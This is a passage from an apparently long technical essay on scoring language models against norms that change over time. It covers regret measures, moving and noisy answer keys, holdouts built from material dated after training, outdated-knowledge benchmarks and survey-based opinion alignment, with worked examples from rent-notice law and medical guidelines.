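In the example, X's worst run is months 7 to 12, when it made six errors and "always B" would have made none. Z's worst run is months 1 to 6, also with six errors, and Y's is months 7 and 8, with two. Adaptive regret therefore reveals the failures of X and Z that static regret for the whole year hid, and the evaluator doesn't need to know when the norm changed.

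Long runs can dominate this measure. As Orabona notes, a guarantee that allows regret of the order of √T over any run is meaningless for a run shorter than √T. A system tested for 10,000 rounds could be wrong in 100 consecutive rounds and stay within a limit of 100. Fixing the length of the run solves this problem. For three-month runs the worst regrets are 3, 2 and 3, and a company could report this measure as the system's worst quarter.

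A system can score well on a window average even if it misses several changes in the norm. *A Stationarity-Based Regret Framework for Time-Varying Nonconvex Composite Optimization* (2026) gives an example in which the best answer flips every round, so the losses within any window of even length cancel out. A system that never moves gets a perfect score on the window average, while its dynamic regret grows in proportion to the length of the test. The same thing happens with the two-answer question if the norm alternates monthly. "Always A" and "always B" each make one error in any two-month window, so neither has any regret within the window, even though both are wrong half the time. An evaluator who publishes a rolling average should therefore also publish the errors for each month.

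### Transition periods

Y's two errors came in the first two months under the new answer. Whether they should count depends on what the norm allowed in those months. Some amendments let people follow either version for a while, and others take effect later. The two cases need different answer keys, although people often call both a "transition period".

| What the key accepts in months 7 and 8 | X | Y | Z |
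|---|---|---|---|
| B only | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| A or B | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| A only, because the change starts in month 9 | 4 | 0 | 8 |

Y makes no errors under either kind of transition. Z makes two more errors if the old rule remains the only valid one during the transition, because "B" is then premature for eight months instead of six. When Anthropic banned cruelty to its models, the old rule remained the only valid one during the five weeks' notice, so a key that accepted either answer in that period would have been too lenient.

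Accepting either answer suits a statute with an explicit grace period. It may also suit a social norm on which people are still divided, but the evaluator then has to choose when the division starts and ends, and a long enough window would excuse almost any delay. The window also contains months in which neither A nor B can be wrong. X's four errors are 33% of all twelve months but 40% of the ten in which it could have failed, so it helps to state which denominator is used.

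### When stale and premature answers do different harm

So far every error has counted equally. Suppose instead that a stale answer adds s penalty points and a premature one adds p. On the moving key without a transition period, the totals are 6s for X, 2s for Y and 6p for Z. Y still has a lower total than Z as long as s is less than three times p. If s is 5 and p is 1, the totals are 30 for X, 10 for Y and 6 for Z. If s is 1 and p is 5, they are 6, 2 and 30.

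Whether it is worse to adopt a new rule too early or follow an old one too late depends mostly on whether the rule became stricter or looser. When the city lengthened its notice period for rent increases, a landlord who adopted the new rule too early only waited another month for the higher rent, while one who followed the old rule too late broke the law. The German rule on tenants' objections became looser. A tenant who sent a signed letter after the law began to accept email lost only the price of a stamp, but one who relied on email too early could have lost the objection.

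The harm from a wrong answer also depends on who is asking. If an assistant told a tenant who had received a valid 30-day notice in December 2025 that the law required 60 days, she might start a dispute she was bound to lose. If the test includes both landlords and tenants, the evaluator should weight the errors separately for each item before seeing the results, because the choice of ratio between the weights can put either Y or Z first.

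Weighting errors unequally also changes the comparator. At five to one, the best unchanging answer is B, with a loss of 6, and the static regrets become 24, 4 and 0. Z now looks ideal, as will any system that always gives the stricter answer. A cautious landlord may want such a system, but its score doesn't show that it can identify the current law.

### What carries over to a released model

An evaluator can use the comparator from online learning without using any of the field's theorems. The evaluator only needs to subtract the errors of a chosen sequence from those of the system, and this works for any system with recorded answers.

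Most of the guarantees assume convex losses, which means that the loss from a blend of two answers is never more than the same blend of their separate losses. This assumption fails for many questions about rules. A system unsure whether the notice period is 30 or 60 days can't play safe by answering 45, since a landlord who follows that advice will break the new 60-day rule and wait longer than the old 30-day rule required. Having the system choose between the two answers at random gets round this in theory, because the expected loss is then convex. But each user gets only one answer, and it may be wrong.

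The guarantees also assume that the learner gets feedback after every round and adjusts. Ordinary alignment training doesn't work this way. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes it as a single pass over a fixed set of preference data, which has to be rerun in full to add later changes. Once the developer releases the model, its weights stay the same until the next version.

A frozen model that gives the same answer every month can't have static regret below zero on that item, because its answer is one of the unchanging answers it is compared against. Y scored −4, so something must have changed. The developer may have released a new version or edited the system prompt, or a search tool may have found a newer page. Questions that state the date are an exception, since a model that learned of a future amendment in training can switch answers on the right day without any such change. Dynamic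 regret in a deployed product thus measures the whole system of model, retrieval and updates.

To find out how much each part reduces errors, an evaluator can test three versions each month: the original model alone, the original model with search, and the current product. If their dynamic regrets over the year are 6, 3 and 2, search prevented three errors and the developer's other updates prevented one more. Without this comparison, an evaluator could learn little about the model from the product's low regret, and a customer who planned to use the model without search might be badly misled.

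Feedback in practice is also less informative than the theory often assumes. A user who gives an answer a thumbs down hasn't said what the right answer was. *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* (2026) studies learners who see only the reward for the action they took. It reports an earlier guarantee for this setting, under a condition on the available actions, of the order of T^(2/3) × P^(1/3) + T^(3/4). With 10,000 rounds and a path length of 100, that is about 3,150, compared with about 1,000 for a learner who sees the whole loss function, again ignoring constants, and also logarithms.

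The theory is too lenient about changes announced in advance, because it assumes the learner must answer before finding out what the norm is, which makes some delay after a change inevitable. The city council passed its 60-day rule three months before it took effect, so an assistant with access to the council's website could have answered correctly in January. When a legislature or company announces a change in advance, the evaluator can reasonably expect zero regret. The theory's usual comparators also take the sequence of norms as given, which is wrong if the system influences the norm.

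### Dynamic regret in preference learning

Some recent systems do get feedback in every round. *PREFER*, by Roy, Capponi and Goyal (2026), summarises product reviews for shoppers and learns which of ten aspects of a product each shopper cares about. It keeps a weight for each aspect, and the weights add up to 1. The aspects in a summary gain weight when the shopper rates it above their usual level and lose weight when the rating is below that level. The language model that writes the summaries never changes, so the system learns only the ten weights. The loss is simple and convex, so a theorem on dynamic regret can apply.

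The bound grows with the path length of the shopper's true weights, which is the sum of the absolute changes in those weights. Moving 30% of the weight from durability to ease of use gives a path length of 0.6, and a complete switch from one aspect to another gives 2. In a simulation where a shopper's interest moved gradually between two aspects, the system followed the shift with a lag. A version that chose reviews partly at random recovered better than one that always took the highest-scoring reviews. This is plausible because a system that shows only reviews matching its current estimate of the shopper's interests will rarely detect a new one.

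Low regret doesn't mean that the system has learned the shopper's preferences, as Roy and colleagues acknowledge. The loss in their theorem is based on how far each rating departs from the shopper's recent average. If equally mediocre summaries all got the same rating, the loss would be zero for any set of weights, and so would the regret. They therefore compare the learned weights directly with the true ones, which is possible only because they simulated the shopper. In a separate study, 61 people preferred summaries tailored to a given scenario in 69.9% of comparisons, but it didn't test adaptation to change.

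The theory is further from practice for training a language model itself. *ATLAS* (Jeon, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers while holding it close to a reference model. The modified version replaces the reference model as training goes on, and the paper derives a dynamic regret bound for an idealised form of it. The proof assumes a finite set of answers, known features for comparing them, and a known limit on the total drift. Jeon and colleagues state that the bound isn't a guarantee for fine-tuning a full language model. Their experiments use program scores as preferences, so they don't show how the method handles changes in what people want.

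Other work gives old preferences less weight. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) reduces the weight of labels exponentially with age, and its convergence guarantee depends on an upper limit on the drift. If the weight falls by 10% a month, a year-old label counts 28% as much as a new one. Liao (2025), in *Overcoming State Inertia*, applies similar weights to the turns of a conversation. Liao argues that standard DPO weights consistency with earlier turns equally throughout a conversation, even when the user's situation has changed. For example, someone who said they loved spicy food may now have a stomach ache. But any such discount also reduces the weight of preferences that haven't changed. Liao's method partly avoids this by exempting the system prompt and safety instructions from the decay in the model's attention.

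A paper can allow for changing preferences and still use a fixed comparator. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), preferences vary from round to round, but the proof compares the learner with the best single policy. X and Z would pass that kind of test. *Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations* (2026) uses a stricter standard, comparing its recommender with the best item at each moment.

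*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes the closest thing to an assistant that learns while in use. Its method updates a model's weights based on how users respond to the model's answers. One test introduced three preferences in turn, each for 500 interactions. The paper reports win rates against the original model but no regret figures. Because the three preferences were complementary, the test shows whether the model can add a preference without losing the earlier ones. Scoring the model against a moving answer key would also require preferences that replace each other and a count of the errors after each replacement.

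### Reporting regret with the amount of change

Suppose a system answers 100 questions a month for a year, and the correct answers to 12 of them change after month 6. If it catches up two months late, as Y did, and makes no other errors, it gets 24 of its 1,200 answers wrong, or 2%. A second system never updates, but only two of the correct answers on its 100-question test change after month 6. It gets 12 answers wrong, or 1%, so its regret is half the first system's even though it never learned the new answers.

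Dividing errors by the number of changes resolves this. The updating system made two errors per change, equivalent to a two-month delay. The frozen one made six, the maximum possible in the time available. Readers can make this comparison if the evaluator reports regret, the number of changes and the length of the test. For norms that change gradually, path length and its unit of distance replace the number of changes. The unit is needed because coding A and B as 0 and 1 gives a path length of 1 per switch, while treating them as two separate weights, as *PREFER* does with its aspects, gives 2.

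Errors per change is still a rough measure, because some errors have nothing to do with change. If a system gets five of the 88 stable questions wrong every month, that adds 60 errors a year, more than twice the 24 caused by delay. The evaluator should report errors on stable and changed items separately. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for web agents whose environment changes over time, similarly states its regret bound in terms of the amount of change to separate errors in learning from losses caused by the change itself.

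The timing of the changes also affects the score. If the twelve changes had come in month 12, the system with a two-month delay would have made only 12 errors before the test ended, the same number per change as a system with a one-month delay. A test with changes near its end therefore needs either to run longer or to include a note that the measured delay is incomplete.

### When the true sequence is itself an estimate

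An evaluator can take the comparator for a statute from the official record, but has to infer the comparator for a social norm or a user's preference from surveys, ratings or choices, all of which contain noise. If that comparator can change in every round, it will follow the noise as well as the norm. When the norm is stable and only the sample varies, a system that tried to match the comparator would end up following random variation. For this reason, Zhang, Lu and Zhou object to using the best answer in each round as the comparator, as do Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) in *Adaptivity and Non-stationarity*.

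Suppose that in the twelve-month example nobody knows the true sequence, and the evaluator asks a small panel for the correct answer each month. The panel replies:

A A A B A A B B A B B B

The replies for months 4 and 9 are mistakes. Using the replies directly as the key gives X 6 errors, Y 4 and Z 6. Y's total doubles, and a perfect system that switched at the right moment would be marked wrong twice. The path length rises from 1 to 5, so the norm looks far more volatile than it is.

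The usual reply is to limit how often the comparator may switch. With no switches, the best comparator disagrees with the panel six times. With one switch, after month 6, it disagrees twice. With three it disagrees once, and it needs five to reach zero disagreements. An evaluator can set a penalty for each switch and choose the sequence with the lowest total of disagreements and penalties. In this example, any penalty between 0.5 and 4 disagreements selects the sequence with one switch after month 6, which is the true one. This wide range is reassuring, because the evaluator would have little reason to trust the date if a small change to the penalty moved the switch.

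Limiting the number of switches works because it gives the comparator far fewer ways to fit noise. Twelve answers with two options each can form 4,096 sequences, but only 24 of them have at most one switch.

The evaluator can then score the models against the smoothed sequence, which restores the scores of 6, 2 and 6. The evaluator can also keep the panel's replies as the key and subtract the smoothed comparator's two disagreements from every model's total. A perfect system then correctly has zero regret, but X and Z score 4 instead of 6 because each gets credit for agreeing with one of the panel's mistakes. If the panel is wrong at random with probability w, this method multiplies a true difference by 1 − 2w on average, so the evaluator can correct for it by dividing by 1 − 2w.

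Averaging the replies over several months involves a similar compromise, because a longer window makes the average less noisy but slower to reflect changes. *Symphony-Coord* (2026) describes this trade-off for a system that assigns tasks to AI agents, and recommends a window of about (T/V)^(2/3) rounds, where T is the total number of rounds and V is the total change. The paper's printed bound reverses the effect of window length in both terms, but the recommended window and the final rate are consistent with the standard result. The formula requires an estimate of V, which is part of what the evaluator was trying to find out.

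Limiting the switches only partly answers the objection. A norm that really did change for one month and change back would look just like the panel's mistake in month 4, and the penalty would erase it. Recent changes are also hard to confirm. With a penalty of 1.5, a new answer has to appear in the last two months' replies before the comparator will switch, so the key for the latest month is always provisional. Noise that isn't random, such as a panel that is consistently behind public opinion, will produce a smooth sequence that puts the change at the wrong date.

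More data per period helps more than a better penalty. If each panel member is independently right 80% of the time, a majority of three will be right about 90% of the time and a majority of nine about 98%. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) covers the harder case in which several sources depart from an ideal judge, perhaps not at random, and gives regret as a function of the total departure. An evaluator rarely knows that total but can estimate it by having experts check a sample of the labels.

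The evaluator should choose the penalty before marking any models, ideally using repeated questions to the same panel, and then show the scores under a stricter and a looser limit. In this example, Y comes first under every limit except zero switches. That limit requires a single answer for the whole year, but A and B each disagree with the panel six times, so the panel's replies can't determine which belongs in the key.

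## Testing on material from after the training data

A moving key shows whether a model gave the right answer in each period, but not how it arrived at that answer. A model that correctly states the 60-day rule for rent increases may have read the rule in training, found it through a search or guessed. A temporal holdout uses only material dated after the model's training data, which is meant to rule out the first explanation.

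### Building the test

The usual alternative, a random split, puts material from the same period in both the training data and the test. If the training data contains a news story about the council's vote on rent notices and a test question is about the same vote, a high score may reflect only memory.

In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) measured how much worse a language model performs on text written after its training data ends. They trained two copies of a model on equal amounts of text and tested both on the same documents from 2018 and 2019. One copy's training text ended in September 2017, while the other's included documents from the test years, as it would under a random split. The first copy's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, was 6% to 16% higher, depending on the collection of documents. The gap widened as the test documents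 got further from the training period. The researchers compared the two copies month by month because some months had longer documents, which were harder for both.

The older copy did especially badly on names in the news and on terms that reflected social change, such as "MeToo" and "BlackLivesMatter". Even this small model, however, could learn from context what its training lacked. On words that were new or had become much more common, its perplexity fell from about 695 at the first occurrence in a document to 76 at the second, if the first was still in its context window.

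To build a holdout for a norm, an evaluator can adapt the design as follows:

1. Fix the cutoff, treating the developer's stated date as an estimate.
2. Collect rule changes that became public only after the cutoff.
3. Confirm that the change alters the answer to the question.
4. Add items from the same areas whose answers stayed the same, with a similar format and difficulty.
5. Group the items by their distance from the cutoff and report each group separately.

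The unchanged items catch a model that assumes everything has changed, for example by always giving a stricter rule than the one it learned.

Unchanged items also help when later questions are harder. If accuracy falls from 30% to 20% on changed items and from 90% to 80% on unchanged ones, greater difficulty could explain the whole decline. *EvoWiki* (2024) groups facts similarly and adds a third category for those that are entirely new since the cutoff. A rule with no predecessor belongs in that category, because there is no outdated answer for a model to give.

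Time since the cutoff matters most when the test uses a representative sample of rules. A frozen model without tools has no more information about an unexpected amendment passed one month after its cutoff than about one passed twelve months after, but more of what it learned will be out of date after twelve months. If 1% of rules change each month, and all are equally likely to change, about 11% of a random sample will have changed at least once after a year (1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.11). That figure is useful for deciding how long to keep using a model, but a test made up entirely of amended rules can't measure it.

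### Five categories of answer

A wrong answer on a changed item may be older than the cutoff. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, separated such cases using 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts, such as who leads a government or coaches a team. Their source, Wikidata, records when each person or company held the position. They define a fact as drifted if:

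a(cutoff) ≠ a(now)

where a(t) is the recorded answer on date t. They then compare the model's answer with the whole recorded history. The examples below come from Llama 2, using a cutoff of September 2022.

| Category | Changed since the cutoff? | What the model gives | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | The right answer | Governor of the Bank of England in 2014: Carney |
| Anachronism | No | An answer that expired before the cutoff | Owner of Dynabook in 2020: Toshiba, instead of Sharp |
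| Stale-recall | Yes | An answer that expired before the cutoff | Coach of PSG in 2026: Tuchel, instead of Luis Enrique |
| Obsolete-current | Yes | The answer that was current at the cutoff | Governor of Pennsylvania in 2024: Wolf, instead of Shapiro |
| Confabulation | Yes | An answer that was never correct, according to the record | Coach of NK Lokomotiva in 2026: Bilić, instead of Jelavić |

The same categories work for rules. Suppose the city required 15 days' notice of a rent increase until 2020, then 30 days until the end of 2025. For a model with a cutoff in mid-2025, "30 days" is obsolete-current, "15 days" is stale-recall and "45 days" is a confabulation. A model that had learned the law perfectly up to its cutoff would be expected to make only the 30-day error. The 15-day answer was out of date before the developer finished collecting the training data. Confabulations need to be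 labeled with some care, because an answer can also fail to match the record if the record is incomplete.

When marking answers, an evaluator should define drift by comparing the answer at the cutoff with the answer on the item's as-of date, instead of with today's answer. Otherwise, if a governor changed in 2025, the fact would count as drifted even in a question about 2024, when the governor at the cutoff was still in office.

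### Outdated answers from before the cutoff

Models also miss changes that their training data cover, so evaluators have to compare a model's failure on a holdout with its performance on earlier changes. In *When Facts Change*, Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called evolveQA from announcements about Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and World Health Organization reports on disease outbreaks. For each of 12 models, they discarded documents from after its training cutoff and used the latest remaining answer as the correct one. evolveQA therefore tests models on changes within the training period rather than after it, as a holdout would.

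On open questions, accuracy was up to 31 percentage points lower than on a control set of facts that hadn't changed. Between 23% and 54% of answers were outdated. Telling the models today's date generally didn't help, though adding details about the topic sometimes raised accuracy by up to 11 points.

When models gave an outdated answer to an open question, they picked the current answer from a multiple-choice version 32% to 45% of the time, depending on the subject. Nakshatri and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the newer fact but failed to recall it. That is probably true in some cases, but a model guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time. Evaluators can more safely conclude that question format greatly affects accuracy, which on changed facts was 12% to 51% for open questions and 53% to 76% for multiple choice.

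Medical questions are closer to norms, since recommendations change with the evidence. In MedChangeQA, the 512-question test from *Facts Fade Fast*, one question asks whether long-term antibiotics help prevent repeated urinary tract infections in children. A 2011 review called for larger studies, so the verdict was "not enough information". By 2019 the evidence supported a benefit, though possibly a small one that doctors had to weigh against antibiotic resistance. The most common change in the set is from insufficient evidence to a definite verdict, and in those cases a model may give the old verdict because it tends to give cautious answers.

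The eight models gave the outdated verdict 32% to 41% of the time. A model choosing at random among the three possible verdicts would do so a third of the time, so these rates are weaker evidence of memorised old medicine than they appear. Six of the eight scored higher against the old verdicts than the new ones, but some of the differences were tiny. Most of the new verdicts predate the models' training cutoffs, so MedChangeQA isn't a temporal holdout.

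A search of one model's open training data found a plausible cause of outdated answers. Older reviews appeared more often than newer ones, having had more time to spread across the web. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* offers a similar explanation for its finding that accuracy was lower on more recent guidelines but didn't drop sharply at the training cutoff. Models may also have got some later guidelines right because they had been trained on the trials those guidelines were based on.

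### Predicting, finding out and admitting ignorance

A model can do well on changed items by predicting the change, learning of it from a source, or, if the scoring allows, warning that its information may be out of date. A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish these abilities, but the evaluator can test them separately by varying the information and questions given to the model.

| Condition | Task | Ability tested |
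|---|---|---|
| No tools | Estimate the chance that the rule has changed by a given date, and say how | Predicting a change |
| No tools | State the current rule, with the option of saying that it may have changed | Admitting possible ignorance |
| Search allowed | State the current rule | Finding out about a change |
| Dated documents supplied | Apply the rule in force on a given date | Using an update |

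**Prediction.** *Is Your LLM Outdated?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced FreshBench, which uses multiple-choice forecasting questions, such as what a president's approval rating will be on a given date. GPT-4o got 62% right on questions from before its release and 39% on questions from July and August 2024, after its release. The answers to the earlier questions may have been in its training data, so the first figure probably partly reflects memorized answers, and the drop doesn't show that the model became worse at forecasting. Scores also tended to fall more for stronger models, possibly because they had memorized more.

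The study defines "nostalgia bias" as higher accuracy on older material and "neophilia bias" as higher accuracy on newer material. It compared the last 20 months before release with three earlier periods and found nostalgia bias more often than neophilia bias. Each period had different questions, so the same pattern could appear if the older questions were easier. The models date from 2022 to 2024, and the result may not hold for current ones.

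**Finding and using an update.** *Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi et al., 2026) tested nine models on 3,050 questions about Bangladeshi customs law, a field in which one official order often amends another. GPT-5.2 averaged 35% from memory, 57% when a program retrieved passages for it and 68% when it received the right documents. Incomplete retrieval may account for the gap of about 11 points between the last two conditions. But nearly a third of the model's answers were wrong even with the right documents, so better retrieval alone wouldn't have fixed them.

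The researchers intended the models' training periods to cover all the documents, so this tests three ways to get information and is not a strict holdout. Developers don't disclose exactly what they train on, so a low score from memory may mean the model never saw a particular order.

Web search can also confuse the model. In the medical guideline study, adding search tools to GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 changed accuracy by between −3 and +14 points. In one failure, the model found the right guideline but also retrieved conflicting pages and answered wrongly. Supplying documents directly removes this problem and shows whether the model can use the update.

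A model given newer evidence can often update its advice, but incompletely. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline for each of 1,709 revisions. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98% of the revisions and gave clinically correct advice in 92% of cases, but included everything that had changed in only 78%.

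The smaller Qwen3-4B, which the researchers studied in most detail, failed to fully incorporate the revision in 41.5% of its answers, but kept outdated content in only 5.9%. Most of its incomplete answers therefore had other faults, such as leaving out a condition on who should receive a treatment. An answer key that only checks for the old recommendation would miss most of these errors. Telling the model to prioritize the revised evidence reduced outdated content to 4.3% but didn't significantly increase how often it fully incorporated the revision.

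**Admitting ignorance.** The medical guideline test included "I don't know" among its options. GPT-4o chose it 37% of the time and GPT-4.1 never did. GPT-4o picked the current guideline in 45% of cases and a wrong option in 9%, while GPT-4.1's figures were 71% and 20%. (The remaining 9% or so of each model's answers were invalid.) If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one costs c points and anything else earns nothing, the scores per 100 questions are:

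- GPT-4o: 45 − 9c
- GPT-4.1: 71 − 20c

GPT-4.1 scores higher until the penalty for a wrong answer reaches about 2.4 times the credit for a right one. Someone using the model for quizzes might reasonably prefer GPT-4.1, while a doctor might prefer the model that abstains more. The questions cover many years of guidelines, most of them from before the training cutoffs, so a test using only later material could give quite different figures.

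Low confidence is a poor sign that an answer is out of date. Elbadry and colleagues tested whether existing methods for estimating a model's confidence or correctness could identify drifted facts. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random drifted question above a random undrifted one, so guessing scores 0.5. The methods averaged 0.49 to 0.56. Among stale-recall answers, 31% were more confident, by one measure, than the typical correct answer. A model that abstains only when its confidence is low will therefore still give many outdated answers.

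Past behaviour is more useful. If a rule has changed ρ times a year on average, and changes come at random, the chance of at least one change in t years is:

1 − e^(−ρt)

A rule that changes once every four years on average has about a 39% chance of changing within two years of the training cutoff. A formula that estimates the chance of change this way scored 0.71 on facts with a history of changes. A classifier that read the models' internal activations scored 0.91 on the same questions. On questions of all kinds about years after the cutoff, the classifier scored 0.80 to 0.93 across six models. In a simulated check of 20% of the questions, it found 63% of the outdated answers, and the formula found 49%.

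The classifier presumably picks up signs that a fact was likely to change, since it can't detect an event that happened after training. The researchers had to train it with labels from dated records. The models had at most nine billion parameters, and the main test covered only four kinds of fact, none of them legal rules. Still, the result suggests that developers could train models to give better-targeted warnings. In a holdout, the evaluator should also check how often a model warns on unchanged items, because adding "this may have changed" to every reply doesn't help the user tell which answers are out of date.

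### How newer information gets into the test

The cutoff can differ between types of document. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) searched the training data of the open model OLMo 2 for texts from the US Federal Reserve's interest rate committee. The latest was dated 2 November 2022, a year before the model's stated cutoff. An evaluator relying on the stated cutoff could wrongly assume that the model had read the committee's own text on a 2023 rate decision.

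Nobody outside the company can run such a search for most commercial models, so some researchers use a model's word probabilities to infer whether a document was in its training data. In the OLMo 2 case, one such method, Min-K%, couldn't distinguish documents in the training data from absent ones of the same type and year, so it may partly be detecting a document's age.

A stated cutoff can also be too early. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes a version of GPT-4o that claimed to have no information about events after October 2023, its official cutoff. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that month. The date might have been a guess, since the press had already discussed a visit, but such a claim doesn't prove that the information is absent from the training data.

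The paper recommends leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using the release date as an upper limit, provided that the system prompt contains no later facts. Both options leave less material for testing. If a developer releases a model four months after its cutoff and replaces it six months later, using the release date leaves only those six months of changes for testing the model while it is current.

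Search can also leak later information when the evaluator wants answers as of an earlier date. Google's date filter returned a page supposedly from January 2024 that mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. Even correctly dated pages can hint at later events, because today's search engine ranks them using what later became important. A search for "jan 6" limited to the years before 2020 returned pages about US politics, although the date had no special political meaning until the 2021 attack on the Capitol. Using a simple keyword search on a saved archive is safer but less convenient.

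Questions can leak their answers. Suppose an evaluator in 2025 asks a model to forecast, as if it were 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows the answer was already settled by 2025 can deduce that it is "no". A test of pending legislation has the same flaw if it includes only bills that passed.

Comparing scores before and after the training cutoff, a common check for leaked answers, can be misleading. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) scored five leading models only on forecasting questions whose outcomes came at least 30 days after the models' stated cutoffs. Four did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions, which the usual check would flag as leakage. The more likely reason is that their training data was more informative about the period just after the cutoff than about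 later months. Zhang and Stadie also prove that scores and outcomes alone can't separate leakage from this legitimate advantage.

One solution is to add a control model whose training ended before any of the test questions were written. Suppose a new model scores 80% on items from before its cutoff and 60% on later ones, while the control scores 55% and 50%. The control can't have memorised either group, so its five-point decline probably reflects harder or more distant items. The other 15 points of the new model's decline would be an estimate of leakage. This assumes that both models would have declined equally without leakage. A control too weak to benefit from recent knowledge would make the estimate too high.

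Zhang and Stadie also suggest looking for a jump in errors at the training cutoff, since ordinary knowledge should fade gradually while memorised outcomes stop there.

When an evaluator scores forecasts by squared error, even a small leak can improve the score substantially. Suppose a forecaster with no leaked information would have given a 40% chance to an event that happened. The squared error is 0.6² = 0.36. If a faint memory of the event moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, the error falls by three-quarters, to 0.3² = 0.09.

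A holdout expires once newer models have trained on its material, so an evaluator comparing two models needs items from after the later of the two cutoffs. On a representative sample of such items, the older model is at a disadvantage because more rules will have changed since it was trained. The result is fair for someone choosing between the models today, but it doesn't show which learned better from the data it had. It makes sense to maintain the procedure for finding and checking new items, and to keep the old questions as a test of recall. Sobhani and colleagues plan to update their customs benchmark periodically as new orders appear.

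### Missing information and bad values

A frozen model without tools has no information about a law that nobody had proposed before its training cutoff. If it tells a landlord that 30 days' notice is enough when such a law requires more, it may be trying to help him obey the law but using an outdated number. The mistake can still harm the tenant, and a company should count it when deciding whether to release the product. But it isn't evidence that the model disregards the law or tenants' interests.

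The evaluator can then supply the new rule and repeat the question. If the model now answers 60 days, the first failure came from missing information. If it still answers 30, the evaluator should ask it to state the rule in the document, its effective date and whether it applies. A model that misreads any of these has a comprehension problem. There is much reason to worry about the model's values only if it describes the rule correctly and still helps the landlord evade it, and even then the evaluator should try different wordings.

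But a model shouldn't believe every rule a user pastes into the conversation. Some of the customs questions began with a confident statement of the wrong version. None of the nine models got more than 28% of these right, even when the correct documents were also in the prompt. A test that supplies only genuine updates would reward a model for accepting whatever it reads, so some items should include a superseded or invented rule alongside an official source.

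A frozen model can still answer well without the new rule. It can give the rule from its training data, indicate roughly how old that information is, and advise the landlord to check with the city before serving notice. An evaluator can fairly mark it down for presenting the rule as definitely current. Social norms often have no official text to supply in the second test, so the evaluator has to describe the change, perhaps from survey results. A poor description could cause a model to fail even if it would have followed an accurate one.

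## Choosing whose public opinion, and from which year

Unlike rules on rent notices, views on marriage or punishment don't change on a known date. To score a model against public opinion, an evaluator has to decide whose opinion to use and from which year, and then measure it.

### From a survey to an answer key

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) turned 1,498 questions from the Pew Research Center's American polls into a test for language models. The answer key for each question is the share of respondents who chose each option. The researchers compared these shares with the model's distribution, which they took from the probabilities it gave to the answer letters.

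The comparison has to respect the order of the options. If everyone in a country answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is close and one that answers "not at all" is as far off as possible, but many common measures would score the two alike. Santurkar and colleagues therefore use the Wasserstein distance, W, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. Moving 10% of the answers by one option costs 0.1. With N options, the largest possible distance is N − 1, so the score for a question is:

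score = 1 − W / (N − 1)

A score of 1 means that the distributions are identical. The score for a whole survey is the average over its questions.

Take the statement "Same-sex couples should have the right to marry", with invented figures for two surveys and a model.

| | Strongly agree | Agree | Disagree | Strongly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, earlier survey | 10% | 25% | 30% | 35% |
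| Public, later survey | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Model | 30% | 40% | 20% | 10% |

W is the sum of the absolute differences between two rows' running totals, added from left to right. The model's totals after the first three options are 30, 70 and 90, and the later survey's are 40, 70 and 90. Only the first totals differ, by 10 points, so W is 0.1 and the score is 1 − 0.1/3, or 0.967. The earlier survey's totals are 10, 35 and 65, which differ from the same model totals by 20, 35 and 25 points, so W is 0.8 and the score is 0.733.

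These scores are easy to overrate. A model with no information about public opinion could give each option 25% and score 0.833 on the later survey and 0.867 on the earlier one, where it would beat the model in the table. A model that always answered "strongly agree", the most popular option in the later survey, would score only 0.667 on that survey, because the measure rewards reproducing how the public is divided. It would help if evaluators always reported the score for an even spread next to the model's.

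The measure also treats every step between neighbouring options as equal. If 10% of the public moves from "agree" to "disagree", the majority may reverse, but a model's score on that question changes by at most 0.033. Averaging across questions shrinks the effect further. If opinion moved as far as in the table on five of 75 questions and did not change on the rest, the model's overall score would differ by only 1.6 points between the two surveys. An evaluator who cares about reversals should separately score the questions where the majority reversed.

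Some apparent changes in opinion are only sampling error. With 1,000 respondents in each survey and opinion near 50%, a difference of up to about four points between two years could easily be due to chance.

### Which population

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) applied the same measure to the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about politics, religion and ethics since 1981. The paper used 144 questions from the survey's seventh wave, covering 66 countries and territories. GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.862. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.786 for Egypt.

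A model's score for a country also depends on the prompt. GPT-5 scored 0.835 for China when asked in English, 0.860 when asked in Chinese, and 0.895 when told in English to answer as a Chinese person would. Evaluators therefore have to report the prompt with the score, and preferably use one that resembles the prompts people in that country will give the model.

Liu and colleagues suggest the average of all countries' answers as an ideal target, since no model can match every country at once. But models with the same average score can differ in which countries they match best. Suppose 90% of people in one country and 10% in another agree with a yes-or-no statement. A model that answers 50% scores 0.6 for both countries. A model that answers 90% scores 1 for the first country and 0.2 for the second. Both models average 0.6, as would a model with any answer in between. Publishing the lowest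 country score alongside the average would show the difference.

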